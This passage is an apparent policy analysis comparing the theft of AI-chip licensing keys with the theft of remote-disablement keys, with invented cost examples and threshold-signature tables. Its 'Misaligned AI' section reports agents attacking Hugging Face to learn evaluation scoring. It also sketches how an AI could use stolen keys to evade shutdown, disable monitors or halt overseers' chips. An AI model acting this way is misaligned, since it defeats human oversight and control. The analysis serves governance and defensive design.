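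The Nvidia limiter is a closer comparison, because removing it would have unlocked computing power in cards that people already owned. But Lapsus$ apparently failed to get the update it demanded, and there is no good evidence of how much it earned from its own bypass. None of the six cases shows a thief selling permission to compute on a large scale, so the hundreds of millions of dollars in the invented example are only a calculation of what such permission could be worth.

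Six cases are too few to give a reliable average, and they leave out thefts that nobody has discovered. This omission probably distorts the comparison most for permitting keys, because an attack that disables thousands of devices is hard to keep secret, while a spy may use a forged signature undetected for years and then stop. SecurityWeek reported that false DigiNotar certificates might still exist a year after the company collapsed. The true delay before discovery could be far longer than in these cases.

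If someone steals the power to disable devices but never uses it, the theft is also missing from the record. The Cyber Safety Review Board links Storm-0558 to the 2011 theft of secret keys from RSA, whose SecurID login devices had tens of millions of users. The Board could not rule out that the group had also stolen other Microsoft keys.

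## Which theft is worse, and for whom

In the invented example, halting all 1,000,000 lawful chips destroys $48 million of rental value a day, while forged licences for the 100,000 diverted chips create $4.8 million a day. A total outage of 18 days therefore destroys $864 million of rental value, the same amount that 180 days of unlicensed use creates. By this measure, the two thefts are equally bad if the authority takes ten times as long to deal with forged licences as to restart halted chips.

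### Speed, visibility, reversibility, numbers and losses

A stolen disablement key causes damage faster than a stolen licensing key. An hour of total outage costs $2 million, and forged licences take ten hours to unlock computing worth that much. The licence thief also has to find customers first, whereas a disablement-key thief with a working delivery route can send a stop command to every connected chip at once.

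A stolen disablement key does damage faster than a stolen licensing key, and its use is easier to detect. If forged licences worked for 40 days, as long as the stolen Microsoft key is known to have been used, they would provide $192 million worth of computing, equal to the cost of a four-day total outage. A three-week outage, the low end of Stryker's recovery time, would cost about $1 billion, though chips that only need a restart should come back sooner.

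The outage ends when the chips restart, unless the command disabled them permanently. A licensing theft is harder to undo. Replacing the key usually doesn't help with diverted chips, and their holders keep whatever they have already computed. A developer who trains a model on unlocked chips can copy the model to other hardware and keep using it after the forged licences stop working.

The example has ten lawful chips for every diverted one. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide and 660,000 had been smuggled into China, a ratio of about 24 to one. At that ratio, a day of worldwide outage would remove as much computing as 24 days of unlicensed use would provide. The known smuggling cases involve Nvidia chips, so the ratio would be lower for a key that covered only Nvidia's.

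An outage caused with a stolen disablement key harms chip owners and their customers, who know they have lost something and roughly how much. When someone uses a stolen licensing key to run chips without permission, no one can readily see or measure the loss. If the authority was right to refuse the licences, the harm falls on the people the refusal protected, perhaps years later and in another country.

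### What rental value leaves out

The authority barred the 100,000 chips because it feared what people would do with them, and the price of a chip-hour doesn't reflect that risk. Measured only by rental value, a licensing theft looks like a gain to the world, because those chips do $864 million worth of work instead of sitting idle. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $139 million, slightly less than three days of total outage, whether the resulting model predicts the weather or helps someone design a biological weapon.

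The price also leaves out the work that depends on the halted chips, including work unrelated to AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, mentions climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modelling as heavy computing that an observer could mistake for AI training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that unplugging a whole data centre would harm any important non-AI computing inside it, and advises against putting AI and important non-AI computing in the same building. A signed stop command could spare the ordinary processors, but it would still halt any non-AI work on the AI chips.

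Rental value also grows steadily with time, but the harms from these thefts don't. An outage may do the most damage in its first few hours, before a hospital or bank has found a substitute. Six hours of unlicensed computing is nearly harmless by comparison, because a training run produces little of use until it is well advanced.

### Who should fear which theft

The table shows which theft matters more to each party. For a state under export controls and for criminals, that is the theft they would gain more from.

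| Party | Theft that matters more | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful chip owners | Disablement key | Their chips stop and their customers may leave. Forged licences cost them little unless the authority replaces the key in a hurry or a competitor uses unlicensed chips. |
| The manufacturer | Usually the disablement key | Customers blame the company that built the switch, and foreign buyers look for other suppliers. A stolen licensing key may be worse if the manufacturer wired its public half into the chips, because only new chips can fix that. |
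| The authority | Licensing key | It can't stop anyone who has forged licences, and it may not know they exist. After a disablement theft it can still stop chips, though owners may no longer tolerate that power. |
| Countries that import governed chips | Disablement key | The thief can now stop their chips, as the foreign authority already could. A stolen licensing key could even protect them from the authority. |
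| A state under export controls | Licensing key in peacetime, disablement key in a war | It may already have diverted chips to run. In a war, halting an enemy's computing could be worth more than adding to its own. |
| Criminals | Licensing key | Customers pay willingly and need new licences. A ransom requires a victim who trusts the thief and an authority that can't restart the chips. |
| The public | Disablement key for immediate harm, licensing key for rare but severe harm | A halt interrupts services people use every day. Unlicensed computing probably affects nobody, unless someone uses it for something very dangerous. |

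The manufacturer could lose customers even if nobody steals anything. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that Nvidia sees fear of back doors and fear of tracking as the same problem, a lack of trust among overseas customers that could reduce its market share. A theft of disablement keys would give those customers a concrete reason to leave.

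After a licensing theft, the authority would have to fall back on ordinary law, such as the July 2026 bill's shutdown orders to companies. The US Department of Homeland Security would issue those orders, according to the German broadcaster DW. The orders would not affect chips in a warehouse the authority doesn't know about.

### China's questions to Nvidia

China has already shown how an importer may react to the idea that a foreign power could disable its chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip designed to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information (TRT World, 2025) and asked the company to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks". It said American AI experts had disclosed that the technology for tracking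 Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature (China Daily, 2025). Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely (Fortune, 2025).

By 12 August, Chinese authorities had advised a range of firms against using the H20, most strongly for government or national security work. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported this, citing people familiar with the matter.

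CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* noted that no public evidence supported the accusation. The regulator had instead cited American lawmakers' demands. Earlier that year, Reuters had reported that Bill Foster was preparing a bill to stop chips from booting without a proper licence. The Chip Security Act was also open to different readings, and a foreign buyer has little reason to rely on the more favourable one. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that would prohibit features that could disable a chip without due process, while CPO Magazine highlighted wording that allowed unspecified mechanisms for "any national security or foreign policy objective".

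China had other reasons to discourage the H20, which competes there with Huawei's chips, so the episode is weak evidence that Chinese officials believed in a hidden switch. It is better evidence that a government may treat even the possibility of one as a reason to buy elsewhere. Ansari expects many states to react this way, and considers the main objection to remote disablement political because it creates "a single point of geopolitical leverage".

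Foster proposed a licence check, while the regulator complained about remote shutdown. An importer may see little difference between the two as long as only the foreign authority holds the key, because the authority can stop the importer's chips either by declining to sign a licence or by sending a shutdown command. After a theft the difference is large, because a thief can stop the chips with the disablement key but not with the licensing key.

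An importer that distrusts the authority might steal the licensing key as insurance, in case the authority ever refused to sign its licences. The authority would be very unlikely to notice the theft, because the importer would not use the key before such a refusal. The theft might do no harm for years, but it would remove the leverage that the licences were supposed to give the authority.

### Misuse

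A stolen licensing key poses the more direct risk of misuse, because it can supply computing to someone the authority turned away. How much it helps depends on how many chips that person needs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) points out that breaking the rules on developing AI would take many compromised chips, while a few would be enough to break the rules on fine-tuning or running a model. Someone who needs only a few can probably find ungoverned chips, so the key matters most to projects that need thousands.

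A government could use a stolen licensing key to cheat on a treaty. It might claim that a shipment of chips had gone missing and move them to a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem", and suggest that the authority could rebuild confidence by refusing licences for the missing chips in a way other states can verify. But a government with the key could run the chips anyway, and the refusal would falsely reassure the other states.

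Forged licences could undermine a worldwide pause in AI development for the same reason. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sets out a plan for such a pause. As Ansari describes it, the plan would rely partly on offline licensing and caps on the number of operations a chip may perform.

A stolen disablement key could help someone misuse AI by shutting down the chips used to defend against that misuse. Aarne and Petrie expect the organisations with the most computing power to use their more capable models to develop countermeasures against the misuse of weaker ones. Someone planning an AI-assisted cyberattack could halt those organisations' chips just beforehand. The halt would need to last only as long as the attack, so an authority that restarted the chips within hours might still be too late.

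### Misaligned AI

A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, might steal a key itself. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. A governance key would be a more valuable target, but presumably a better protected one.

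An AI system with a stolen licensing key could keep running after the authority withdrew permission. People could still cut the power, but Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that very strong AI systems run across many computers, with no single plug to pull. Licensing helps here because the chips stop by default. If a system incapacitated its overseers, nobody would sign new licences and its chips would stop within days. This is the only safeguard that works when nobody is left to operate it, and a system with the key could evade it by signing its own licences.

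An AI system with a stolen disablement key could halt its overseers' machines. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned that misaligned systems, as well as malicious people, might exploit a remote disablement mechanism in this way. Developers already use separate AI classifiers to filter a model's inputs and outputs. If those classifiers ran on chips subject to remote disablement, a stop command could leave the model unmonitored.

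This attack has two weaknesses. The system must be able to target the command to avoid stopping its own chips. The failed monitor also alerts staff, and if they respond by stopping everything the monitor covered, they stop the system too.

Ma and Forzani consider an AI system that can run code throughout the host computer but can't alter the chip's hardware. They expect it might try to intercept or block a genuine command to slow down. If it had stolen the key, it could also send false commands. With Forzani's toggle, a copy of the system running on other chips could restart the chips the authority had stopped.

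A licensing key seems more useful to a system that needs to keep running unnoticed for months, and a disablement key to one that needs a few hours without supervision.

### Concentration of power

A thief can use a disablement key to remove rivals by halting their chips. Aarne and Petrie observe that if a country's military consisted largely of AI systems, whoever controlled those systems would in effect control the country. If the systems depended on governed chips, someone planning a coup might not have to command them, because halting the ones that could resist might be enough. But the advantage would last only until the authority restarted the chips, so the plotters would have to secure lasting control within a few hours or days.

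A stolen licensing key gives a small group more computing power without taking any from its rivals. The theft can even work against concentration of power, because a lawful authority may itself abuse licences. Aarne and Petrie warn that a government issuing a separate licence for each device could restrict particular users as it pleased. A leaked key would make those users safer.

### Freeing one's own chips and halting everyone else's

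Aarne and Petrie describe a combination of the two powers that would be worse than either alone. Suppose the rules on every state's chips expire unless all the states sign an update. One state finds a way to free its own chips from the rules, then refuses to sign, and everyone else's chips lock. That state then has unrestricted computing while its rivals have almost none. Aarne and Petrie think the fear of one state escaping the rules could make an agreement unacceptable to many key states.

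A stolen licensing key could give a state the same advantage as discovering a technical weakness in the chips. Suppose that two blocs, A and B, each own 500,000 of the example's lawful chips, and that every licence needs both blocs' signatures. Bloc B secretly copies A's licensing key. It can then supply both signatures for its own chips, on whatever terms it likes, and stop signing for A's. If licences last six days and renewals are evenly spread, all of A's chips are idle within six days, at a cost of $24 million a day. B's share of the lawful chips in use rises from half to all.

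B stops A's chips with a power it already held lawfully, not with the stolen key. The theft removes B's main reason not to use that power, because A can no longer respond by refusing to sign for B. A licensing key is therefore far more dangerous when stolen by another lawful signer than by a smuggler. To get the same result, an outsider would have to steal a second key that could stop chips, or a single firmware-signing key that gave both powers.

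### Would a mutual power to disable survive a theft?

Aarne and Petrie also see some value in the power that makes this attack possible. A state that is militarily strong but falling behind in AI may be tempted to use force while it still can, and the leverage of a veto over chips would give it an alternative. They compare the veto with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which states deter one another's attempts to seize a decisive lead in AI by threatening sabotage. The veto would be a less destructive version, and it could be narrower, covering only new kinds of training run, or only research chips and not those that run critical services.

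*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that MAIM would be stable. Deterrence works only if the important decision-makers on every side already believe in it, and there may always be someone who doesn't. If MAIM did hold for several years, it might encourage developers to build AI systems that seek power, because those systems would have to prevail over a strong adversary. Both objections also seem to apply to a veto over chips, though halting chips is easier to reverse than bombing a data centre.

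Theft adds a further problem, which a simple model by Aarne and Petrie helps to explain. Two blocs can each keep an agreement or break it and race for dominance. Suppose a bloc values winning the race 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance of power, has a 75% chance of winning if it breaks the agreement first, and sees a 10% risk that the race ends in catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie find that both blocs could then prefer to keep the agreement. For illustration, let the present balance be worth 1, winning 1.5, losing 0 and a catastrophe −1. Breaking the agreement is then worth

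0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.91

which is less than 1, so the bloc keeps it. Now suppose the bloc has stolen its rival's licensing key. If it can free its own chips and halt the other side's, it might expect to win 95% of the time:

0.9 × 0.95 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.18

With these values, breaking the agreement is worthwhile once the chance of winning exceeds about 81%. A bloc that merely suspected such a theft might also break the agreement first.

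A thief outside both blocs would have a different effect, depending on how the veto works. If every licence needs both signatures, an outsider with one bloc's key can neither run a chip nor stop one. An outsider with both keys could run diverted chips, but each bloc could still halt the other's chips by refusing to sign. The thief would upset the balance between the blocs only by selling one bloc the other's key, which might well be the most profitable use of it.

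If the veto works through stop commands, each bloc holds a disablement key for the other's chips. An outsider who copied B's key could halt A's chips with a command that looked like it came from B. B couldn't prove that it hadn't sent the command, and A's obvious response would be to halt B's chips. Deterrence requires each side to know who attacked it, but A could tell from the command only which key was used, not who used it.

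Outsiders seem to have taken over a hidden weakness before. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard method of generating random numbers for encryption. According to CPO Magazine, malicious code found in firewalls in 2015 suggested that hackers, possibly backed by the Chinese government, had turned the same method into their own spying tool.

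A mutual veto could therefore survive an outsider's theft of a licensing key, as long as the key didn't reach either bloc. It looks much less likely to survive the theft of a disablement key, unless the blocs had agreed to investigate before retaliating and trusted each other enough to do so while their chips were disabled. Ansari notes that people have proposed sharing the authority to disable chips among several states, but only as a concept.

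### The case for each answer

One could argue that stealing the disablement key is worse because the harm is more certain. A halt hurts people who have done nothing wrong, and the number of chips it could reach grows with every lawful sale. Forged licences are useful only to people who have barred chips, many of whom could buy ungoverned chips or rent computing instead. This argument holds only if the halt reaches most of the chips and lasts for days, and if the barred computing isn't especially dangerous. If the export controls mainly protect a commercial lead, for example, a smuggler's extra computing does the world very little harm.

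The opposite view is that licensing theft is worse because its harm is harder to undo. After a disablement theft, halted chips restart and their owners make up some of the lost work. If a licensing theft lets someone train a dangerous model, nobody can be sure of deleting every copy, and the authority may not find out about the model until someone uses it. This argument holds only if the authority was refusing the right people and a lack of computing power was holding them back. It becomes stronger as ungoverned chips age and fewer alternatives remain.

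Which theft is worse depends heavily on these assumptions. At the earlier estimate of $90 million in lost sales a day, an 18-day outage costs about $1.6 billion. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a model trained with forged licences could do $100 billion of damage. The licensing theft is then worse if it raises the chance of that damage by more than 1.6 percentage points. If the authority could restart the chips in six hours, the threshold would fall to about 0.02 percentage points. Nobody can estimate such a probability that precisely. The calculation also leaves out the chance that a halt itself causes a catastrophe, for example by stopping a military's AI systems during a crisis.

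## How splitting keys and choosing defaults trades one risk for the other

An authority can give several people or states a key each and have chips accept a message only if enough of them have signed it. In Security Magazine, Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards institute, gave two reasons for sharing authority this way: a sole key holder might turn corrupt, or might fall ill or go on holiday. With AI chips, a corrupt holder could forge licences, and a holder's absence could stop licences from being issued. NIST says such schemes typically trade off security goals against each other, including the secrecy of keys and the availability of the system.

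### How many signatures a chip should require

Petrie and Aarne wrote out the check for firmware updates as a short program. The chip stores the public key of every authorised signer. It checks the signatures attached to an update, skips any from an unauthorised signer or a signer it has already counted, and accepts the update once it has found k valid signatures. The chip could check licences the same way.

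A thief needs k of the n keys to forge a licence. Licences are blocked once n − k + 1 holders have lost their keys or refuse to sign, because fewer than k holders can then sign. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so for a given n, requiring a thief to steal one more key also means that one fewer lost key or refusal is enough to block licences.

Suppose there are five holders. Over some period, each has a 5% chance of having their key copied and a separate 5% chance of losing it or refusing to sign. If the holders fail independently, the chance that at least three of them fail is

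10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.00116

or about 0.12%. The table gives the result for each choice of k.

| Signatures required (k) | Keys needed to forge a licence | Chance of forgery | Missing holders needed to block licences | Chance of blockage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 22.6% | 5 | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3% | 4 | 0.003% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 3 | 0.12% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.003% | 2 | 2.3% |
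| 5 | 5 | 0.00003% | 1 | 22.6% |

With one key and one holder, both chances would be 5%. Requiring three signatures out of five makes each about 43 times smaller. Requiring only one signature, or all five, makes one risk negligible and the other more than four times as large as with a single key.

The best choice of k, the number of signatures required, also depends on how much harm each failure would do. Going from three signatures to four is worthwhile only if a forgery would do more than 19 times as much harm as a blockage. Going from four to five is worthwhile only if a forgery would do nearly 7,000 times as much.

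Even cryptographers have misjudged this tradeoff. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* describes how their professional association split the key to its 2025 election among three trustees and required all three shares to decrypt the result. This stopped any two trustees from colluding to decrypt it, but one trustee lost his share and the association had to annul the election. For the rerun, it required only two of the three shares. If each trustee independently has a 5% chance of losing their share and a 5% chance of being willing to collude, that change cuts the chance of a blocked result from 14.3% to 0.7% and raises the chance of successful collusion from 0.01% to 0.7%.

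A copied key raises only the risk of forgery and a destroyed key only the risk of blockage, but a corrupt holder raises both. The authority should therefore estimate separately how likely each holder is to contribute to forgery and to blockage. If each holder had a 5% chance of having their key copied but only a 1% chance of losing it or refusing to sign, requiring four signatures would give a 0.003% chance of forgery and a 0.1% chance of blockage. The four-signature requirement would then look better than it does in the table.

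The smallest figures in the table are the least believable, because they assume that the holders fail independently. Suppose all five keep their keys in the same model of hardware security module, and there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it would let one intruder copy every key. The chance of forgery is then at least 1%, however many signatures the chips require. With five required, that is more than 30,000 times the figure in the table. Holders may also refuse together. If three of the five are allied states, one political decision could block every licence that needs three signatures.

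In April 2026 an attacker defeated a two-of-five signing scheme at Drift, a decentralised finance platform on the Solana blockchain, without stealing a key. According to the security company BlockSec (2026), the attacker used phishing or misleading requests to get two of the five members of Drift's security council to sign malicious transactions in advance, and took about $285 million. Industry experts suspected North Korea (Garcia, 2026). The two members would have been unlikely to fail independently, but the same campaign deceived them both.

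Licensing could be even more exposed to this kind of trick. Nobody could read two billion licences a day, so the holders' computers would have to sign automatically, presumably after checking each request against a list of permitted chips. Separate keys would help much less if all five holders used the same list, because an intruder who added 100,000 diverted chips to it would get genuine signatures from all of them.

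With stop commands, k signers must agree before a chip halts. If k is five, a thief needs all five keys to halt anyone's chips, but one lost key or one refusal prevents the authority from stopping a dangerous system. When missing signatures block a licence instead, lawful chips turn off. A chip owner would therefore want licences to need few signatures and stop commands to need many, while someone mainly worried about dangerous AI would want the reverse.

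Splitting keys is routine in finance, but nobody has yet built a prototype that requires several parties to approve a training run, according to Ansari. One open question is what a chip should do when a signer fails to respond.

### Several states as signers

Aarne and Petrie, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose different thresholds for different messages. They suggest that any one of several major states could license a chip, and the first row of the table shows this arrangement with five states. A thief would steal the key of whichever state guarded it worst. Even without a theft, one state could license chips that the other four wanted to bar. The arrangement protects owners from abuse of power but does little against smuggling.

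*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of the same series, also considers requiring signatures from a majority of the states or from all of them. A majority would be safer against theft, for the reasons in the table.

For changes to the rules that chips enforce, Aarne and Petrie would require every signer's approval. A thief with four of five keys still couldn't change anything. But the signer with the most relaxed attitude to risk would decide how strict the rules could be, and a larger group would take longer to agree, which is a serious problem if AI is developing quickly. Aarne and Petrie also consider voting, but expect major states to insist on enough votes to block a change. (They put this at n − k votes. It takes one more, since k votes would otherwise remain.)

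Each set of rules would expire after about three months (perhaps one month for the first versions, to get bugs fixed quickly), so all the chips could lock if negotiations failed. If each of five signers has a 5% chance of being missing or unwilling, at least one will be 22.6% of the time. Letting a majority extend the old rules cuts the chance of a lock to 0.12%, because three of the five would have to fail. It also stops a state that has freed its own chips from locking everyone else's by itself. Majority extension works less well with few signers, because if there are only three blocs, two can refuse an extension together and make demands of the third.

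Extensions also create a way to cheat. If all five states agreed to stricter rules, three of them could secretly sign an extension of the old rules for their own data centres, and their chips could not detect that newer rules existed. A thief with three keys could do the same for diverted chips, or with one key if an extension needed only one signature. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting messages. That would restrain a dishonest state, but not a thief who had extracted the key and used it on another computer.

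### Computing that is always allowed

When their licences or rules expire, chips could fall back to a baseline of computing that nobody can take away, rather than stop completely. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights. It makes blocked licences less harmful. It would also limit what a thief could do with a stolen disablement key, as long as the hardware ignored any command to go below the baseline.

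A simple baseline would let chips without a valid licence run at a fraction of normal speed, which is 1% in a RAND proposal that Ansari describes. In the invented example, this would hardly help lawful owners, whose million chips would still lose $47.5 million of their $48 million a day. The 100,000 diverted chips would together do the work of 1,000 chips at full speed and would need nearly eight years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

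A higher baseline would help both lawful owners and the holders of diverted chips. Lawful chips outnumber diverted ones ten to one, so on a day when licences fail, the baseline would give lawful owners ten times as much computing in total. But the holders of diverted chips would use it every day. If licences failed on fewer than one day in ten, the baseline would supply more computing to diverted chips than it saved for lawful ones.

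Limiting cluster size would target dangerous uses more precisely than limiting chip speed. Chips could run freely in clusters too small to be very dangerous, if they could confirm that their cluster had only a slow connection to the outside. Aarne and Petrie would set the maximum size to match the computing power that malicious people can get anyway. A hospital with a few chips could carry on as usual, as could smugglers' customers with small clusters, but a company with 100,000 chips in one network could not.

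Authorities could also sign particular workloads as safe, such as running a well-tested model with its safeguards in place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that doing this for the most popular models could let most chips that only run models work without a licence. Owners would then need licences mainly for development, and a failure at the authority would interrupt far fewer everyday services.

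Nobody could withdraw such approvals, but a model's dangers may become clear long after its release. The key for approving workloads would also be worth stealing, because a thief could use it to approve a dangerous workload permanently. Petrie and Aarne point out that nobody could patch a flaw in the baseline without the users' cooperation, and those exploiting the flaw would have reason to refuse.

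### Long or short licences

Short licences stop barred chips sooner, but also lawful ones if the authority can't sign. If licences last L days and their renewals are evenly spread, a blockage of t days costs lawful owners

$24 million × t² ÷ L

as long as t is no greater than L. On the other side, a diverted chip has on average half a licence left when the authority bars it, so 100,000 of them can still produce computing worth $2.4 million × L.

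| Licence length | Lawful owners' loss in a three-day blockage | Computing left to the diverted chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $120 million | $2.4 million |
| 6 days | $36 million | $14.4 million |
| 30 days | $7.2 million | $72 million |
| 90 days | $2.4 million | $216 million |

These figures assume that the authority bars all the diverted chips at once and that nobody has stolen its key. A thief with the licensing key can keep renewing licences of any length, and licence length doesn't limit what a thief can do with a stolen disablement key.

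Licences also affect how quickly new rules take effect. If each licence sets a minimum firmware version, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, a chip with a three-month licence can keep running older firmware for up to three months after an update. They propose delivering frequent licences over one-way links. This would work for Petrie's 2024 design but not for the main version of the 2025 design, because chips in that version have to send random numbers out.

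Unused signatures should also expire quickly. Approvals on Solana normally lapse soon after signing, but BlockSec explains that the attacker used a feature that kept Drift's approvals valid indefinitely. The random numbers in Petrie's 2025 design already prevent anyone from stockpiling licences. The replay counter in Forzani's kill switch seems to offer less protection, because a signed but unsent command could stay valid until a newer one arrived. An expiry time on stop commands would close that gap, but the chip would need a reliable clock, and enough signers would have to be reachable at short notice.

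### Separate keys for batches of chips

Giving each batch of chips its own key would limit the damage from a stolen disablement key, just as it would for a stolen licensing key. With ten equal batches, one stolen disablement key would halt 100,000 of the example's lawful chips instead of a million, costing $4.8 million a day instead of $48 million. If the manufacturer has wired the public keys into the chips, separate keys are one of the few ways to contain a theft.

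But ten keys also give thieves ten targets. If each key has a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance that at least one is stolen is about 40%. On average, theft still exposes 5% of the chips, the same as with a single key. Splitting the chips into batches makes small losses more common and a total loss extremely rare. That is worthwhile if the harm grows faster than the number of chips affected, as it would if halting every chip could start a war. This benefit disappears if the authority keeps all ten keys in the same vault, because a thief could then take them all at once.

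The risk from a stolen key also depends on how the manufacturer groups chips into batches. If one customer bought most of a batch, a stolen disablement key for that batch would be well suited to attacking that customer. Assigning keys to chips at random would avoid this and make it harder for a smuggler to collect thousands of chips that all accept the same stolen licensing key.

### Slowing chips, or waiting before they stop

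An authority could design its chips so that a command can slow them but not disable them. Ma and Forzani argue that this suits threats the authority is unsure about, because a slower AI system gives people time to investigate. The controls can also slow some tasks more than others. In Ma and Forzani's simulations, cutting the L2 cache to an eighth of its size slowed prompt processing by about 80% but hardly affected answer generation. Performance settled at its new level within 80,000 clock cycles, far less than a thousandth of a second.

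If commands could slow the example's million chips by half at most, a thief with the disablement key could destroy $24 million of rental value a day instead of $48 million. The hardware has to enforce this limit, because a thief who could order a full stop would do that instead. Owners may also take longer to recognise a slowdown as an attack, which could cancel out the saving. A slowdown would also leave a dangerous system running at half speed. If chips without a licence slowed by half instead of stopping, the diverted chips would produce computing worth $2.4 million a day with no stolen key.

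A delay before a stop command takes effect would give people time to spot a forgery and cancel it. QuillAudits, which sells monitoring services for blockchains, notes that on 27 March, five days before the theft, Drift moved its council to a two-of-five threshold with no delay. With a one-day delay, somebody might have noticed the takeover in time.

If AI chips waited a day before obeying a stop command, a false command would do almost no harm as long as someone cancelled it in time. Even if nobody did, owners could save their work and warn their customers. But the delay would also prolong a real emergency by a day, giving a dangerous AI system time to copy itself to chips outside the scheme. Dalrymple wanted rules that could change every ten minutes for this kind of emergency.

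Someone also has to hold the power to cancel stop commands. If any one of five keyholders could do it, a thief with one stolen key could cancel every genuine stop command. If three had to agree, a thief would need three keys, but the real keyholders might not agree in time.

The authority could combine the two approaches by slowing chips to half speed immediately and stopping them a day later. If someone cancelled a false command after two hours, the owners of the million chips would lose $2 million worth of computing. The two steps could also require different numbers of signatures, much as Petrie and Aarne suggest for large and small firmware updates. If two of five key holders could order a slowdown but four had to approve a full stop, the authority could react quickly, and a thief with two keys could slow the chips but not stop them.

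### Limits that nobody can undo

An authority could promise never to use chips in certain ways and build that promise into the chips. Dalrymple wanted updates to be able to permanently rule out some future policies, while still letting a quorum of signers change its own membership. If an update permanently ruled out remote shutdowns, a thief who later stole enough keys to sign new rules couldn't allow them.

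*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes such limits as probably infeasible in early versions. Engineers would need a precise language for writing rules, with exact definitions of terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch". They would also need a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever update, so it would have to be almost perfect from the start. There is also little guarantee that those with the power to make the rules would agree to limit that power.

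A simpler version is a ratchet, which allows rules to become more permissive but never stricter. Aarne and Petrie note that voluntary updates would have nearly the same effect, since owners would install only the ones they liked. A thief who stole the signers' keys could not restrict anyone's chips, but could sign a very permissive update for the diverted chips, and nobody could then tighten the rules on them. The signers also couldn't force owners to fix security flaws. A ratchet therefore makes more sense if the first rules are very strict, which Aarne and Petrie imagine happening after a major AI accident.

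A thief who stole enough keys to approve a permanent limit could forbid useful work forever, or forbid the authority from ever replacing the stolen keys. Permanent changes should therefore need more signatures than ordinary ones, and probably a long delay.

### Which choices reduce both risks

Requiring signatures from a majority of separately guarded keys reduces the risk of both forged licences and wrongful halts, as does making unused signatures expire quickly. Giving each batch of chips its own key reduces the worst-case harm from either kind of theft, but not the average harm. Letting a majority of signers extend existing rules, but requiring all of them to change the rules, also carries less of both risks than relying on a single signer, though it slows rule-making. The other choices mainly shift harm between chip owners and the public that the controls are meant to protect.

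| Choice | Effect on unlicensed computing | Effect on wrongful halts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five signatures instead of one key | Less likely | Less likely | Reduces both, if the holders are independent |
| One of five signatures for a licence | More likely | Much less likely | Moves harm from owners to the public |
| Five of five signatures for a licence | Much less likely | More likely | Moves harm from the public to owners |
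| More signatures for a stop command | Harder for the authority to stop | Less likely | Moves harm from owners to the public |
| All sign new rules, a majority extends old ones | Harder to forge new rules; old ones may linger | Less likely | Reduces both compared with one signer, but slows new rules |
| Always-allowed baseline | Diverted chips get some computing without a key | Less harmful | Moves harm from owners to the public |
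| Shorter licences | Ends sooner after the authority refuses | More harmful if licences fail | Moves harm from the public to owners |
| Unused signatures expire quickly | Harder to prepare | Harder to prepare | Reduces both, but signers must be reachable |
| Separate keys for batches | Smaller worst case | Smaller worst case | Reduces the worst case of both, if the keys are stored apart |
| Slowing instead of stopping | Continues at reduced speed | Less harmful per hour, but harder to notice | Moves harm from owners to the public |
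| Delay before a stop command works | Continues during the delay | Much less harmful if someone cancels | Moves harm from owners to the public |
| Irreversible limits on new restrictions | Harder to correct | Less harmful | Moves harm from owners to the public |
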